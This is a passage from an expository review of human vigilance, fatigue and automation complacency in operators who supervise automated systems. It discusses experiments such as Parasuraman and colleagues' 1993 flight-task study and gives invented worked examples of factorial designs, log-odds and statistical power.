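Many researchers treat the vigilance decrement as a symptom of fatigue. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* (2018) calls it one of the best-studied signs of cognitive fatigue, and *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (2024) attributes it to increasing fatigue. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, also call it a sign of fatigue-related decline, but they distinguish mental fatigue, which builds up during a task, from sleepiness, which comes from sleep loss and disruption of the body clock. Chong and Baldwin suggest that the rival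 theories of the decrement may describe different kinds of fatigue, with underload theories describing passive fatigue and theories in which attention runs out describing active fatigue.

Experiments also support treating fatigue and vigilance decrement as one concept. Sleep loss and time on task both produce lapses on the PVT, and Basner and Dinges report that performance deteriorates faster during the test in sleep-deprived people than in alert people. Tucker and colleagues (2009), in *The Variable Response-Stimulus Interval Effect*, found that sleep deprivation impaired the ability to maintain attention over minutes but not the ability to prepare a response over seconds. Sleep loss therefore seems to affect the same ability that declines during a long watch.

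*Functional Equivalence of Sleep Loss and Time on Task Effects* (Veksler and Gunzelmann, 2018) makes the strongest version of this argument, that sleep loss and time on task impair performance through the same mechanism. In the paper's computer model, thinking is a series of steps lasting about 50 milliseconds each, and fatigue makes some of the steps fail. A single failure, called a microlapse, causes a short delay, and a long run of failures causes a lapse.

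In *No Evidence That Sleep Deprivation Effects and the Vigilance Decrement*, Altmann (2018) replied that the behavioural data were too weak to support such an extraordinary claim, and that if the modelling favoured either side, it pointed to distinct mechanisms.

A later model, described in *A Unified Model of Fatigue in a Cognitive Architecture* (Khosroshahi, Salvucci and colleagues, 2019), partly supports this. It was meant to reproduce PVT results both from people who had stayed awake for 88 hours and from people who had done a 35-minute version of the test. The researchers first multiplied the effect of sleep loss by the effect of time on task. This version could match the lapses early in the sleep-deprivation experiment or the sleep attacks later on, but not both. The model worked better when they kept the two effects separate and added them.

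Another reason they added the effects was that, in the 35-minute test, neither the previous night's sleep nor the time people woke up predicted how much they slowed down. But only 20 people took that test, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

Adding the effects can still produce the faster decline found in tired people. In the model, a step fails when its strength drops below a threshold. A long watch might weaken the steps equally in a rested person and a tired person, yet cause more failures in the tired person, whose steps were already close to the threshold. Time on watch and tiredness could therefore be separate causes even if they lead to the same kind of breakdown.

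Sleep-related fatigue and the vigilance decrement also differ in onset and recovery, which supports treating them as two concepts. The decrement appears within minutes in people who have slept normally, whereas sleep debt builds over days. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* (2022), people doing a 30-minute PVT improved after a 15-minute break, whether they rested or cycled. A 15-minute break cannot remove a sleep debt that remains after ten hours in bed.

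Sleep loss also impairs performance on many different tasks. Van Dongen and colleagues found deficits on all their cognitive tasks, although Spaeth and colleagues describe some planning and word-production tests on which sleep-restricted people did no worse. The vigilance decrement is more closely tied to the particular period of monitoring, since even a telephone call could relieve it in Mackworth's observers. If an operator remains slow at everything after a break, sleep loss is the more likely explanation.

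Passive fatigue is much harder to distinguish from the decrement by comparing a break with a night's sleep, because both can begin within minutes in a rested person. The best evidence for a difference is that the students in the simulator were still slow to brake after switching from supervising to driving. This suggests that passive fatigue can spread to another task, at least for a few minutes, though the recent handover makes the result less certain.

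Saxby and colleagues point to another possible difference. People doing vigilance tasks often stop concentrating and try to avoid the task, but the passively fatigued drivers reported as much effort to concentrate as the control group. Researchers need a falling detection rate to show a vigilance decrement, but they can find passive fatigue from a loss of engagement before anyone misses a signal.

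In practice, it makes sense to treat sleep-related fatigue as a separate cause of missed signals, and passive fatigue and the vigilance decrement as overlapping descriptions of what can happen during a monotonous watch. It is still useful to name passive fatigue separately, because the remedy may be more work instead of rest. Saxby and colleagues cite an experiment in which an interactive trivia game reduced fatigue in drivers who had too little to do. In a control room, however, a second task can also draw attention away from the automation, which is one of the conditions for complacency. The maintenance log could have helped the operator stay alert while making them less likely to look at the gauge.

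## Automation complacency: how reliable automation reduces checking

Any attention the operator gives to the maintenance log cannot go to the gauges. Suppose that when the controller was new, the operator checked the cooling line every few minutes and always found the pressure within limits. After some months, the operator expects the next check to show the same thing. The log needs filling in, and each entry brings the operator closer to finishing, whereas another check of the gauges almost never changes anything. The operator starts to check less often, or only glances at the gauges and takes in little. Then the controller fails, and the abnormal reading is on display for twelve minutes before the operator notices it.

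### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this account with a simulated flight task on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe the main experiment in detail. Each of 24 adults did three jobs at once. They did two of them by hand throughout, using a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window and switching pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level.

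The third job was to supervise automation that monitored four gauges for temperature and pressure. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, one of the pointers moved away from its normal position. Usually the automation detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault and press the key for that gauge before the simulation reset the pointer.

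For some people the automation's reliability was constant. It caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%), which left two for the person, or 9 (56.25%), which left seven. For the others its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

The researchers predicted that constant automation would produce more complacency. They based this on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed attitude that people form when they first encounter a device and that strengthens each time the device behaves the same way. Such an attitude should be less likely to form when the automation keeps changing.

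Participants first practised all three jobs by hand for ten minutes, giving them equal attention. The researchers then told them that the gauges would be automated and that they should concentrate on the target and the fuel. They also warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The experiment ran for four 30-minute sessions.

People with variable automation detected about 82% of its failures, compared with about 33% for people with constant automation. Both groups had done similarly well when they monitored the gauges by hand, so the constant group could do the job. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they responded or how well they did the other two jobs, so the variable group did not gain its advantage by responding more slowly or neglecting those jobs.

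For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the automation off, so participants had to detect all sixteen faults in each block themselves. The constant group's detection improved but stayed below the variable group's.

The instruction to concentrate on the other jobs probably explains some of the missed failures, because people who rarely checked the gauges were partly doing as they were told. It cannot explain the gap between the groups, because the groups received the same instructions. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation were much more reliable, between 99% and 100%, but they did not test this.

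### Low detection from the start

Detection in the constant group was low early in the experiment and stayed low rather than declining. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in each of the next eleven. The gap widened as the variable group improved, with its detection rate passing 80% after the fourth block. The 20 minutes that the published paper mentions is therefore roughly how long the two groups took to separate, not when people began to tire of watching.

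Both groups watched the same gauges for the same length of time, so a vigilance decrement would have lowered detection over time in both. The result was the first experimental sign that complacency is a separate effect.

However, the experiment was not designed to detect a small decrement. Someone whose automation failed twice in a block could score only 0%, 50% or 100% for that block, and practice might have hidden a slight decline. Neither problem comes close to explaining a difference of almost 50 percentage points between people who had spent the same time on the task.

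### Why competing tasks matter

In the published paper's second experiment, which brought the total number of participants to 40, people supervised only the gauges and caught nearly all the failures under either kind of automation. Steady automation alone therefore did not make people miss failures, at least in a short experiment where failures came every few minutes.

In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 other people did the same three jobs, and for some of them the computer took over one job for ten minutes at a time. When it took over the target or the fuel, people responded to the gauges faster. Their accuracy also improved, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance, and practice reduced the benefit. People seem to have used the attention freed by automation for the remaining work.

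People kept less of their attention on the automated job. The researchers had programmed the automation to make occasional small errors, such as letting the target drift, and asked people afterwards what they had noticed. People reported 50% of the errors in tracking the target, 40% in monitoring the gauges and 25% in managing the fuel. They answered from memory, so they may have noticed more than they reported.

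Competing work might also stop operators from tracking how well an aid is performing, so that they rely on their earlier judgement of it. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) raises this possibility but did not test it, because its participants had only one task, classifying vessels. If this is right, an operator who formed a good opinion of the controller over eleven quiet months could keep that opinion through a busy night when the controller had begun to malfunction.

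Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes Debra Jones and Mica Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incident reports. When pilots had failed to monitor something, the most common reason was distraction by another task. That fits the laboratory experiments, but distraction alone is not evidence of complacency, because an urgent radio call can distract a pilot even from a system the pilot does not trust.

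### Looking less, and looking without noticing

If people miss failures because they check less, their eye movements should show it. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers using an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

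The controllers who missed that conflict had looked at the radar display less, according to the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The radar showed the aircraft themselves, so a controller could have found the conflict there without the aid. This is the simplest version of complacency, in which people rely on the aid, look less at the information behind it and miss what the aid has missed. The result also shows that complacency is not limited to students in a laboratory, and Merritt and colleagues report that researchers have observed it in experts as well as novices.

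In 1997, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the window in which people were tracking the target, so that anyone doing the tracking was already looking in the right place. People still missed automation failures, which doesn't fit the explanation that they miss them because they are looking elsewhere.

People can therefore look at a gauge without taking in that its pointer has moved, because their attention is on the target in front of it. Complacency can make checks less thorough as well as less frequent. The result also casts doubt on putting the cooling-line gauge next to the maintenance log as a remedy. The operator would no longer have to turn round to see the gauge, but could still fail to read it.

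The timing of the 1993 experiment shows how hard it is to tell rare checks from shallow ones. Each failure stayed on the gauge for ten seconds. Suppose a person glances at the gauges at regular intervals of T seconds, with T at least ten, and registers the fault in a share q of the glances that fall on one. Then:

share of failures detected = q × 10 / T

In this invented example, if every glance is a proper check (q = 1), a person who detects 33% of failures is glancing about every 30 seconds, and a person who detects 82% is glancing about every 12 seconds. But someone who glances every 15 seconds and notices only half the faults they look at also detects 33%. The detection rate alone cannot distinguish this person from the one who glances every 30 seconds, though an eye tracker would record twice as many glances.

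People can also look at a display less for reasons other than complacency, so infrequent glances are not proof of it. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 people supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether its actions were correct. The wait between actions varied from 8 to 92 seconds. People responded more slowly after long waits, which the researchers attributed to disengagement from the task. They explored the display less both after long waits and as the session went on. Other measures, including blinks and how far the eyelids were open, distinguished the effect of waiting from the effect of time on task. With so few people, it is too early to use these measures to diagnose individual operators.

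Car makers already rely on gaze to decide whether a driver is paying attention. In Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, the simulated car warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds, or for more than ten seconds in any thirty. The car sometimes failed without warning while its display still showed the automation as active. Despite the gaze monitoring, enough drivers responded critically late or badly for the researchers to call their behaviour alarming. Some may have glanced away for less than the permitted time. Others may have looked at the road without following what the car was doing, which gaze monitoring could not have detected.

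### Does trust predict missed failures?

There is only weak evidence that people who report more trust in a machine check it less and miss more failures. Researchers need to show this link to support the common explanation that complacent operators trusted the machine too much, because trust is an attitude and complacency is a way of behaving.

Some studies have linked people's attitudes to automation with how well they monitor it. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which people who trusted an automated system more monitored it less effectively. Gawron describes a 20-item questionnaire that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed to measure a person's potential for complacency, partly through attitudes to everyday machines such as cash dispensers. In 2001, Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 40 students, who then did a version of the three-job flight task. Those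 who scored above the median on the questionnaire were worse at monitoring the automated system.

But those students were also worse at tracking the target, which they did by hand. Their scores correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday slips, such as failing to notice signposts, and at 0.60 with a measure of how easily they got bored. The questionnaire may therefore have identified people whose attention wanders in general. Such people would miss more failures whether or not they trusted the automation.

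Studies of drivers also conflict. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek note in *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) that several found a correlation between trust and monitoring, while others did not. In their own simulator experiment, 40 people could watch videos on a tablet while the car drove itself. When they added heavy rain, slight swerves and the threat of losing money, drivers trusted the car less, watched the road more and took over more often, much as the trust explanation predicts.

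In the final drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers immediately trusted it less and monitored it more. Their monitoring dropped again as soon as the swerving stopped, but their trust took time to recover. During that period, their trust ratings would have been a poor guide to how closely they were checking.

Nkusi and colleagues followed people for longer, with 45 drivers each making five 25-minute trips through a simulated city on separate days. In one group, the car handled every situation until it failed. In the other, it sometimes reached a known limit and asked the driver to take over. Encountering these limits kept drivers' trust closer to what the car could do, sustained their monitoring and improved how they intervened. Trust and monitoring were related, but the researchers could not isolate trust as the cause because the requests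 also gave drivers practice at taking control and regular reminders that they might have to. The two groups were also run as separate studies, so other differences between the participants could have contributed.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US military aviators on a newer version of the multitask battery. They found no sign that the aviators' general trust in technology or their trust in this particular system predicted how they used the automation. However, the aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was higher.

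Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust. The researchers also measured use of the automation rather than missed failures, and a pilot can leave an autopilot on for an entire flight while checking it constantly. Still, the workload result fits the 1993 experiment, in which having other work to do made a large difference. An investigator will learn more by finding out what else the plant operator had to do than by asking whether the operator trusted the controller.

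### When checking rarely is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss failures that occur between checks.

This objection applies to the 1993 experiment. With the more reliable of the constant systems, each block contained two ten-second failures, so the gauges showed an uncaught fault for at most 20 seconds in every 600. A missed fault did no damage, because the simulation soon corrected it. The researchers had also asked people to concentrate on the other jobs. Under those conditions, glancing at the gauges every half minute might be a reasonable way to divide attention.

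Other results from the same experiment are harder to reconcile with sensible checking. If people had matched their checking to the risk, those whose automation failed seven times a block should have checked more often, and caught a larger share of the failures, than those whose automation failed twice. The two groups did not differ significantly. People with variable automation faced an average of four or five failures a block, fewer than the less reliable constant group, yet caught far more. They did so without measurably worse performance on the target or fuel tasks, so the others could apparently have checked more with little loss on those tasks, although the groups were small enough to hide a modest loss. The results suggest that people responded to how steady the automation seemed rather than how often it failed.

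The plant operator has a stronger case. If procedures require a check of the cooling line every five minutes, day and night, then operators across all shifts checked it about 96,000 times in the eleven months before the controller failed, and found nothing. The only justification for checking so often is the harm that a late response would do.

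## How an experiment can separate the three causes

The 1993 experiment compared steady automation with variable automation. Nobody monitored the gauges by hand for the full two hours, and the researchers did not test sleep-deprived people, so the experiment could not measure all three causes. To do that, a researcher would vary whether people monitor by hand or supervise automation, whether a failure comes early or late in the watch, and whether people are rested or sleep-deprived. The experiment would test all eight combinations of these factors, which psychologists call a factorial design.

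The people who monitor by hand, who provide the manual baseline, need to have as many faults to catch as the people who supervise automation. If the automation handles 14 of 16 faults and leaves two, the manual group should also have two. Otherwise faults will be common for the manual group but rare for the people supervising automation.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. They show the share of failures that rested people detect.

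| Invented example | Early in the watch | Late in the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 90% | 80% |
| Automated | 70% | 60% |

People who monitor by hand detect 85% on average and people who supervise automation detect 65%, so the automation effect is 20 percentage points. Average detection is 80% early and 70% late, so the time effect is 10 points. Detection falls by 10 points in both rows, which means the two effects do not interact.

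This pattern would suggest both complacency and a vigilance decrement. The manual group has no automation to rely on, so its decline must come from the long watch itself. The automated group is already 20 points behind early on, before time on watch could have had much effect.

Now suppose that people who supervise automation detect only 40% of late failures. Their detection falls by 30 points while the manual group's still falls by 10:

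interaction = (70 − 40) − (90 − 80) = 20 points

Automation now lowers the score by 30 points on average, but the drop is 20 points in the first half of the watch and 40 points in the second.

The interaction alone is not enough to identify its cause, because either of two explanations could account for the 40%. Supervising may be more monotonous than monitoring by hand, so that passive fatigue builds up or the vigilance decrement becomes steeper. People may also check less as they learn that the automation usually works.

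The researcher then repeats all four conditions with sleep-deprived people. The most informative result is their detection rate early in the watch without automation. If that rate is 75%, compared with 90% for rested people, neither automation nor a long watch can explain the 15-point gap. If the gap is also 15 points in the other three conditions, sleep loss adds to the other effects. A wider gap late in the watch would mean that tired people decline faster, and a wider gap under automation would mean that sleep loss especially impairs their supervision of automation.

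All these percentages cover only the failures that the person has to catch. If the automation handles 87.5% of faults and the person detects 60% of the rest, they catch 95% in total, which is better than the manual group at any point in the watch. Managers who recorded only uncorrected faults would correctly conclude that the automation helped, but they would not learn that their operators had become worse at catching what it missed.

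### How the analysis can create or hide an interaction

The choice of scale can determine whether an interaction appears at all. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of missed failures, whereas a fall from 70% to 60% increases it by only a third. Many statistical analyses therefore use the odds, the number of detected failures divided by the number of missed ones, and take the logarithm:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

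Here p is the share of failures detected. On a log-odds scale, two groups decline equally if their odds of detection fall by the same factor. The manual group's odds fall by a factor of 2.25, from 9 to 1 at 90% detection to 4 to 1 at 80%.

| Invented change from early to late | Fall in percentage points | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, 90% to 80% | 10 | 2.25 |
| Automated, 70% to 60% | 10 | 1.56 |
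| Automated, 70% to 51% | 19 | 2.24 |
| Automated, 70% to 40% | 30 | 3.50 |

With the original 60%, there is no interaction in percentage points, but the manual group declines more in log-odds. With 51%, the automated group declines almost twice as much in percentage points, but the groups decline equally in log-odds. With 40%, the automated group declines more on both scales. Neither scale is the correct one, so researchers should choose between them before seeing the results. An interaction that appears on only one scale is weak evidence about how the causes combine.

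An easy task can also create a false interaction through a ceiling effect. If people who monitor by hand catch 99% of faults, their attention can slip a good deal before they miss many more. The automated group starts with a lower detection rate, so a similar slip in attention can produce a larger drop in the faults it catches.

In their 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found that practice reduced the benefit of automating another job. They considered a ceiling effect as a possible reason, since accuracy on the gauges perhaps could not go much higher. But the benefit also disappeared for response times, which could still have improved, so a ceiling probably wasn't the whole reason. A ceiling is harder to rule out in the 1993 experiment where people had only the gauges to watch, because their near-perfect detection could have hidden a small difference between the two kinds of automation.

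Interactions also take a lot of data to detect. In the example with 40%, if people face N failures in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the interaction (its typical error from chance alone) is roughly:

standard error = √(0.70 / N)

The 0.70 is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four conditions. In the 1992 report, six people used automation with a constant reliability of 87.5%, and each faced two failures in a ten-minute block, for 12 failures in total. With 12 failures in each condition, the standard error of the interaction is 24 points, which is larger than the interaction. An 80% chance of detecting the interaction would require about 140 failures in each condition. These calculations assume that the failures are independent tests.

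A person's responses to successive failures are not independent, because someone who notices an early failure may check more carefully from then on. The late result then partly reflects the early failure. A researcher can avoid this by giving each person only one failure, early for half the people and late for the other half. But 140 failures then require 140 people, and the rested half of the experiment alone requires about 560.

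### Is it the automation, or are failures just rare?

People miss rare targets more often than common ones even when no automation is involved. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage images. Cox (2026) writes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that both hits and false alarms typically fall when targets are rare. This suggests that people adopt a stricter response criterion and give up searching sooner.

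Some of these misses are easy to prevent. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people responded more quickly when targets were rare, and many of their misses were hasty responses they could correct if the task let them. An operator who glances at a normal-looking gauge and goes back to the log may make the same kind of hasty judgement, but nothing prompts a second look.

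Reliable automation makes failures rare by definition:

failures left for the person = faults × (1 − reliability)

The 1993 experiment had 96 faults an hour. Automation that was 56.25% reliable left 42 of them for the person, and automation that was 87.5% reliable left 12. At 99% reliability, it would leave about one. Leaving 12 an hour at 99% would have required 1,200 faults an hour, or one every three seconds, and that would have been a very different task. It is much easier to match the groups by giving the manual group fewer faults.

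If people missed failures only because failures were rare, those whose automation failed more often should catch a larger share. In the 1993 experiment, detection was not significantly better with seven failures a block than with two. But May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who monitored by hand. If the manual group's faults were no more frequent, rarity does not fully explain why people using automation detected fewer.

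In *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 new people and the same levels of reliability, using an eye tracker. This time, only the constant, highly reliable automation led to poor detection. People whose automation was constant but less reliable did about as well as people whose automation varied.

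Bagheri and Jamieson then compared groups in the blocks where the variable automation was 87.5% reliable, so that everyone in the comparison had two failures to catch. People with variable automation caught significantly more of them than the others did. The researchers concluded that the rarity of failures alone could not explain the poor detection.

The comparison was not entirely equal, because people with variable automation alternated between blocks with two failures and blocks with seven, so failures were less rare for them over the whole session. The average failure rate could account for most of the 2004 results, since the only group that did badly had two failures in every block, while the others averaged 4.5 or seven. The best evidence against rarity as the explanation comes from the 1993 group with constant, less reliable automation, which had the most failures to catch and detected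 few of them, but the 2004 experiment did not reproduce that result.

Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original, since they could not obtain every detail of it. The instructions may be part of the difference, because the original instruction was to concentrate on the target and the fuel, while Bagheri and Jamieson describe the three tasks as equally important. People told to concentrate on other tasks might keep neglecting the gauges however often the automation failed.

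Later results are mixed too. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that monitoring got worse as reliability increased. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise several automated displays with 70%, 85% and 95% reliability. People detected about the same share of failures at each level, but did worse when their workload was high. Each person watched all the displays together, so they may have judged how common failures were across the whole task rather than for each display.

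Foroughi and colleagues also found that people overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention to the display. When the automation misses a fault, as the plant's controller did, the person gets no such cue. An experiment that combines both kinds of error into one score could therefore underestimate how often people overlook misses.

People probably miss some failures under reliable automation because the failures are rare, but these experiments can't show how many. None of them had a manual group that watched for equally rare faults over the same length of time.

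### Time also teaches people about the machine

A long session gives people more evidence that the automation works, so complacency can grow with time just as a vigilance decrement does. The eye-tracking data from 2004 show how hard it is to tell the two apart. During the first 30 minutes, people with constant, highly reliable automation left longer and longer gaps between looks at the gauges. After that, the gaps shortened towards those of the other groups.

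The early increase fits either explanation. Bagheri and Jamieson thought the later decrease was evidence against complacency that develops during long use of reliable automation. They suggested that these people may have looked more often because they had little confidence in their ability to catch failures.

Being asked about trust may also explain why the gaps began to shrink. At the end of each session, people rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing each task. The first session ended after the third block, so the gaps began to shrink just after people had first answered these questions, which may have reminded them to check the automation. The pause between sessions may have refreshed them too, but in that case the gaps should have grown again during the next session.

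The trust ratings were inconclusive. People who trusted the automation more tended to go longer between looks at the gauges (a correlation of 0.34) and to detect fewer failures (−0.39). But average trust did not differ significantly between the reliability conditions. Bagheri and Jamieson estimated that, with six people in each condition, they had only a 30% chance of detecting such a difference.

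A researcher could separate the effect of time on task from that of experience with the automation by switching the automation on at different points. One group would supervise it from the start, while another would monitor by hand for an hour before the automation took over. After 70 minutes, both groups would have been monitoring for the same time, but the first would have seen the automation work for 70 minutes and the second for only ten. If the first group checks the automation less, it has probably learned to do so from its longer experience with it. The researcher would also need to measure task engagement, because the second group's first hour would have been less monotonous.

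Testing people again the next morning would also help, because a night away should remove most of a vigilance decrement, but they will still remember that the machine worked.

### Using remedies to identify the cause

Researchers can also learn why detection fell by testing what restores it. A break should reverse a vigilance decrement, sleep should reverse a decline caused by fatigue, and experiencing an automation failure should make a complacent person check again.

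Breaks relieve the vigilance decrement, as they did for Mackworth's observers and in much shorter modern tasks. They seem to do less for complacency. In the 1993 experiment, detection in the constant group stayed low across four separate sessions. If tired attention had been the main problem, people should have done better at the start of each session.

But the studies of air traffic controllers found that breaks also help tired people for a while. If the plant operator had improved after a walk, an investigator could not have ruled out lack of sleep as the cause. Improvement after sleep would not settle the question either, because a person who sleeps also gets a break from the task. A fairer test would compare a nap with an equally long rest awake, and allow time for grogginess to clear before measuring performance.

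Temporarily returning a task to manual control has had clearer effects on how people monitor automation. In the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people did the usual three jobs over three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring fell below a set standard took over. The control groups kept the automation throughout.

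All the groups detected few failures during their first 40 minutes with automation. That period included the first ten minutes of a new session, which again suggests that starting a new session did little to improve detection. The two groups that took manual control for ten minutes detected significantly more failures once the automation resumed.

Some of the people chosen for their low scores would have improved anyway, because a low score is partly bad luck, especially when there are few failures to catch. This cannot explain the improvement in the group where everyone took over. Recovery from hard work does not easily explain the improvement either, because people spent the ten minutes doing more work.

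This makes complacency the most likely explanation, but manual control changes more than a person's opinion of the automation. It interrupts the watch, which can relieve a vigilance decrement by itself. People also deal with faults more often, because they now have to catch all of them. They get practice at spotting a pointer in the wrong place, and they have more to do, which should relieve passive fatigue. A busier task may also help a sleepy person stay awake. Researchers have recorded fewer microsleeps when people combined a simple tracking task with a second task than when they did the tracking task alone, although the combination led to more lapses of attention than a reaction-time test did.

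Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, proposed a computer model of how automation affects human performance. The model is a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of their connections. Farrell and Lewandowsky argued that researchers already knew when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, for example by returning control to the operator from time to time, but lacked a strong psychological theory to explain it. Learning can explain both complacency and recovery, since people who have learned to leave a task to the machine could also unlearn it.

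Letting people experience a failure should be the most direct test of complacency. The 1993 experiment came close to this at the end, when the automation went off and the constant group improved. But the improvement could have come from any of three changes at that point: the automation stopped helping, people had a chance to discover that it had failed, and the number of faults they had to catch rose from two or seven a block to sixteen.

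The effect of seeing failures may also be brief. In a simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers relaxed as soon as the car stopped swerving.

If a person performs better after a failure, that does not prove they had been complacent, because extra failures also counteract the effect of rarity. In visual search with no automation, researchers reduced the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets, by adding trials with known targets and telling people afterwards how they had done. When people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. In the plant, practice with a stuck valve might therefore not help an operator notice a failed pump.

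An experiment can also change what people know about the automation without adding failures or giving them a rest. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson told people how the automation's reliability depended on the situation. Detection improved significantly under constant, highly reliable automation, the condition that had produced the worst results before. The researchers attributed this to people understanding the automation better and dividing their attention more efficiently.

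That is good evidence that beliefs about automation affect monitoring, because being given information does not make up for lost sleep. It is weaker evidence about how much of the original problem was complacency. Bagheri and Jamieson compared their results with those of earlier experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Knowing when failures are likely also lets people concentrate at those moments, which would help a drowsy or inattentive person as much as a complacent one.

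A stronger experiment would compare several remedies. People would supervise automation for an hour, then spend ten minutes in one of four randomly assigned groups. One group would continue as before, one would rest, and two would take over the gauges, one with two faults to find and the other with sixteen. Everyone would then supervise the same automation again. If rest worked as well as manual control, the long watch would be the more likely cause. If manual control worked only with sixteen faults, the problem would be that failures had been too rare. If two faults were enough and rest did nothing, complacency would be the best explanation.

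## Experiments that vary automation and time on task

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested people with and without automation, early and late in a two-hour watch. Forty students monitored a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft on two flight paths. Their hardest task was to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which meant repeatedly comparing the numbers beside each aircraft. Half the students did this unaided. The others had a computer aid that alerted them to these pairs, but the researchers warned them that it would miss a few and that catching those was an important part of the task.

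Each pair stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, so it was about 92% reliable. One miss came roughly 15 minutes into the session and the other in the last 15 minutes. The unaided students saw the same two pairs, so their results provide a manual baseline at both points.

| | Early pair | Late pair |
|---|---|---|
| Detected with the aid | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
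| Detected without the aid | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time with the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Average time without the aid | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Detection fell by about the same amount in both groups, which is what a vigilance decrement without complacency would produce. The unaided students also became slower across the full set of pairs, from an average of 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 seconds in the second.

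The aided students were significantly slower to find the early pair, but not the late one. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the opposite, because they thought students would rely on the aid more as the session went on. The early delay could have causes other than complacency. The unaided students had already found several pairs by eye, whereas this was the first one in the session the aided students had to find for themselves. Finding it also showed them that the aid really did fail, which may have made them check more carefully afterwards.

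Both groups also had to report an easier signal, three Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude. They spotted every one and were no slower at the end than at the beginning, so they had not stopped looking at the screen. Their performance declined on the harder task of comparing numbers.

The lack of a lasting impairment fits the 1993 finding that people supervise automation well when they have nothing else to do. But with 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference in late detection is about 13 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable impairment.

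### A single failure in half an hour

Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, examined how doing other tasks at the same time affects people's monitoring of automation. They divided 36 students into three groups. One group supervised automation while doing other tasks, another only supervised the automation, and the third did a simpler monitoring task. The automation failed only once in a 30-minute session, either early or late, so no earlier failure in the same session could alert participants to it.

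In the multitask group, detection fell from 83% during practice, when students monitored by hand, to 58% when they supervised automation. In the group that only supervised, it fell from 100% to 88%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Students missed late failures more often than early ones in both the multitask group and the simple task.

The simple task provides the clearest evidence of a vigilance decrement, because those students had no other work competing for their attention. Both complacency and time on task could have affected the multitask group, whose low detection under automation suggests complacency. The group's extra late misses suggest that time on task lowered detection further, though growing complacency could also explain them.

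The comparison with manual monitoring doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because the manual baseline was a short practice block that always came first. The students were fresh when they monitored by hand and had been working for longer when they supervised the automation, so some of the drop from 83% to 58% could come from time on task. Practice could have had the opposite effect, because the students were still learning the task during the baseline. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper's count of failures missed during the practice block doesn't match its percentages.

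It is also unclear how much more the automation reduced detection in the multitask group. Detection fell by 25 percentage points in that group and by 12 in the group that only supervised, a difference of 13 points. But the perfect practice score may reflect a ceiling effect, and it makes a comparison in log-odds impossible.

Even so, the experiment supports treating complacency and the vigilance decrement as separate effects. Students missed more failures late in a simple task, where competing work could not plausibly have made them complacent. With automation, they were worst at detecting failures when they had several tasks to do.

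### Accepting advice is different from monitoring

Half an hour is short compared with a work shift. In a longer experiment, 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The researchers kept the workload low, at about two events a minute across all the tasks, to encourage passive fatigue.
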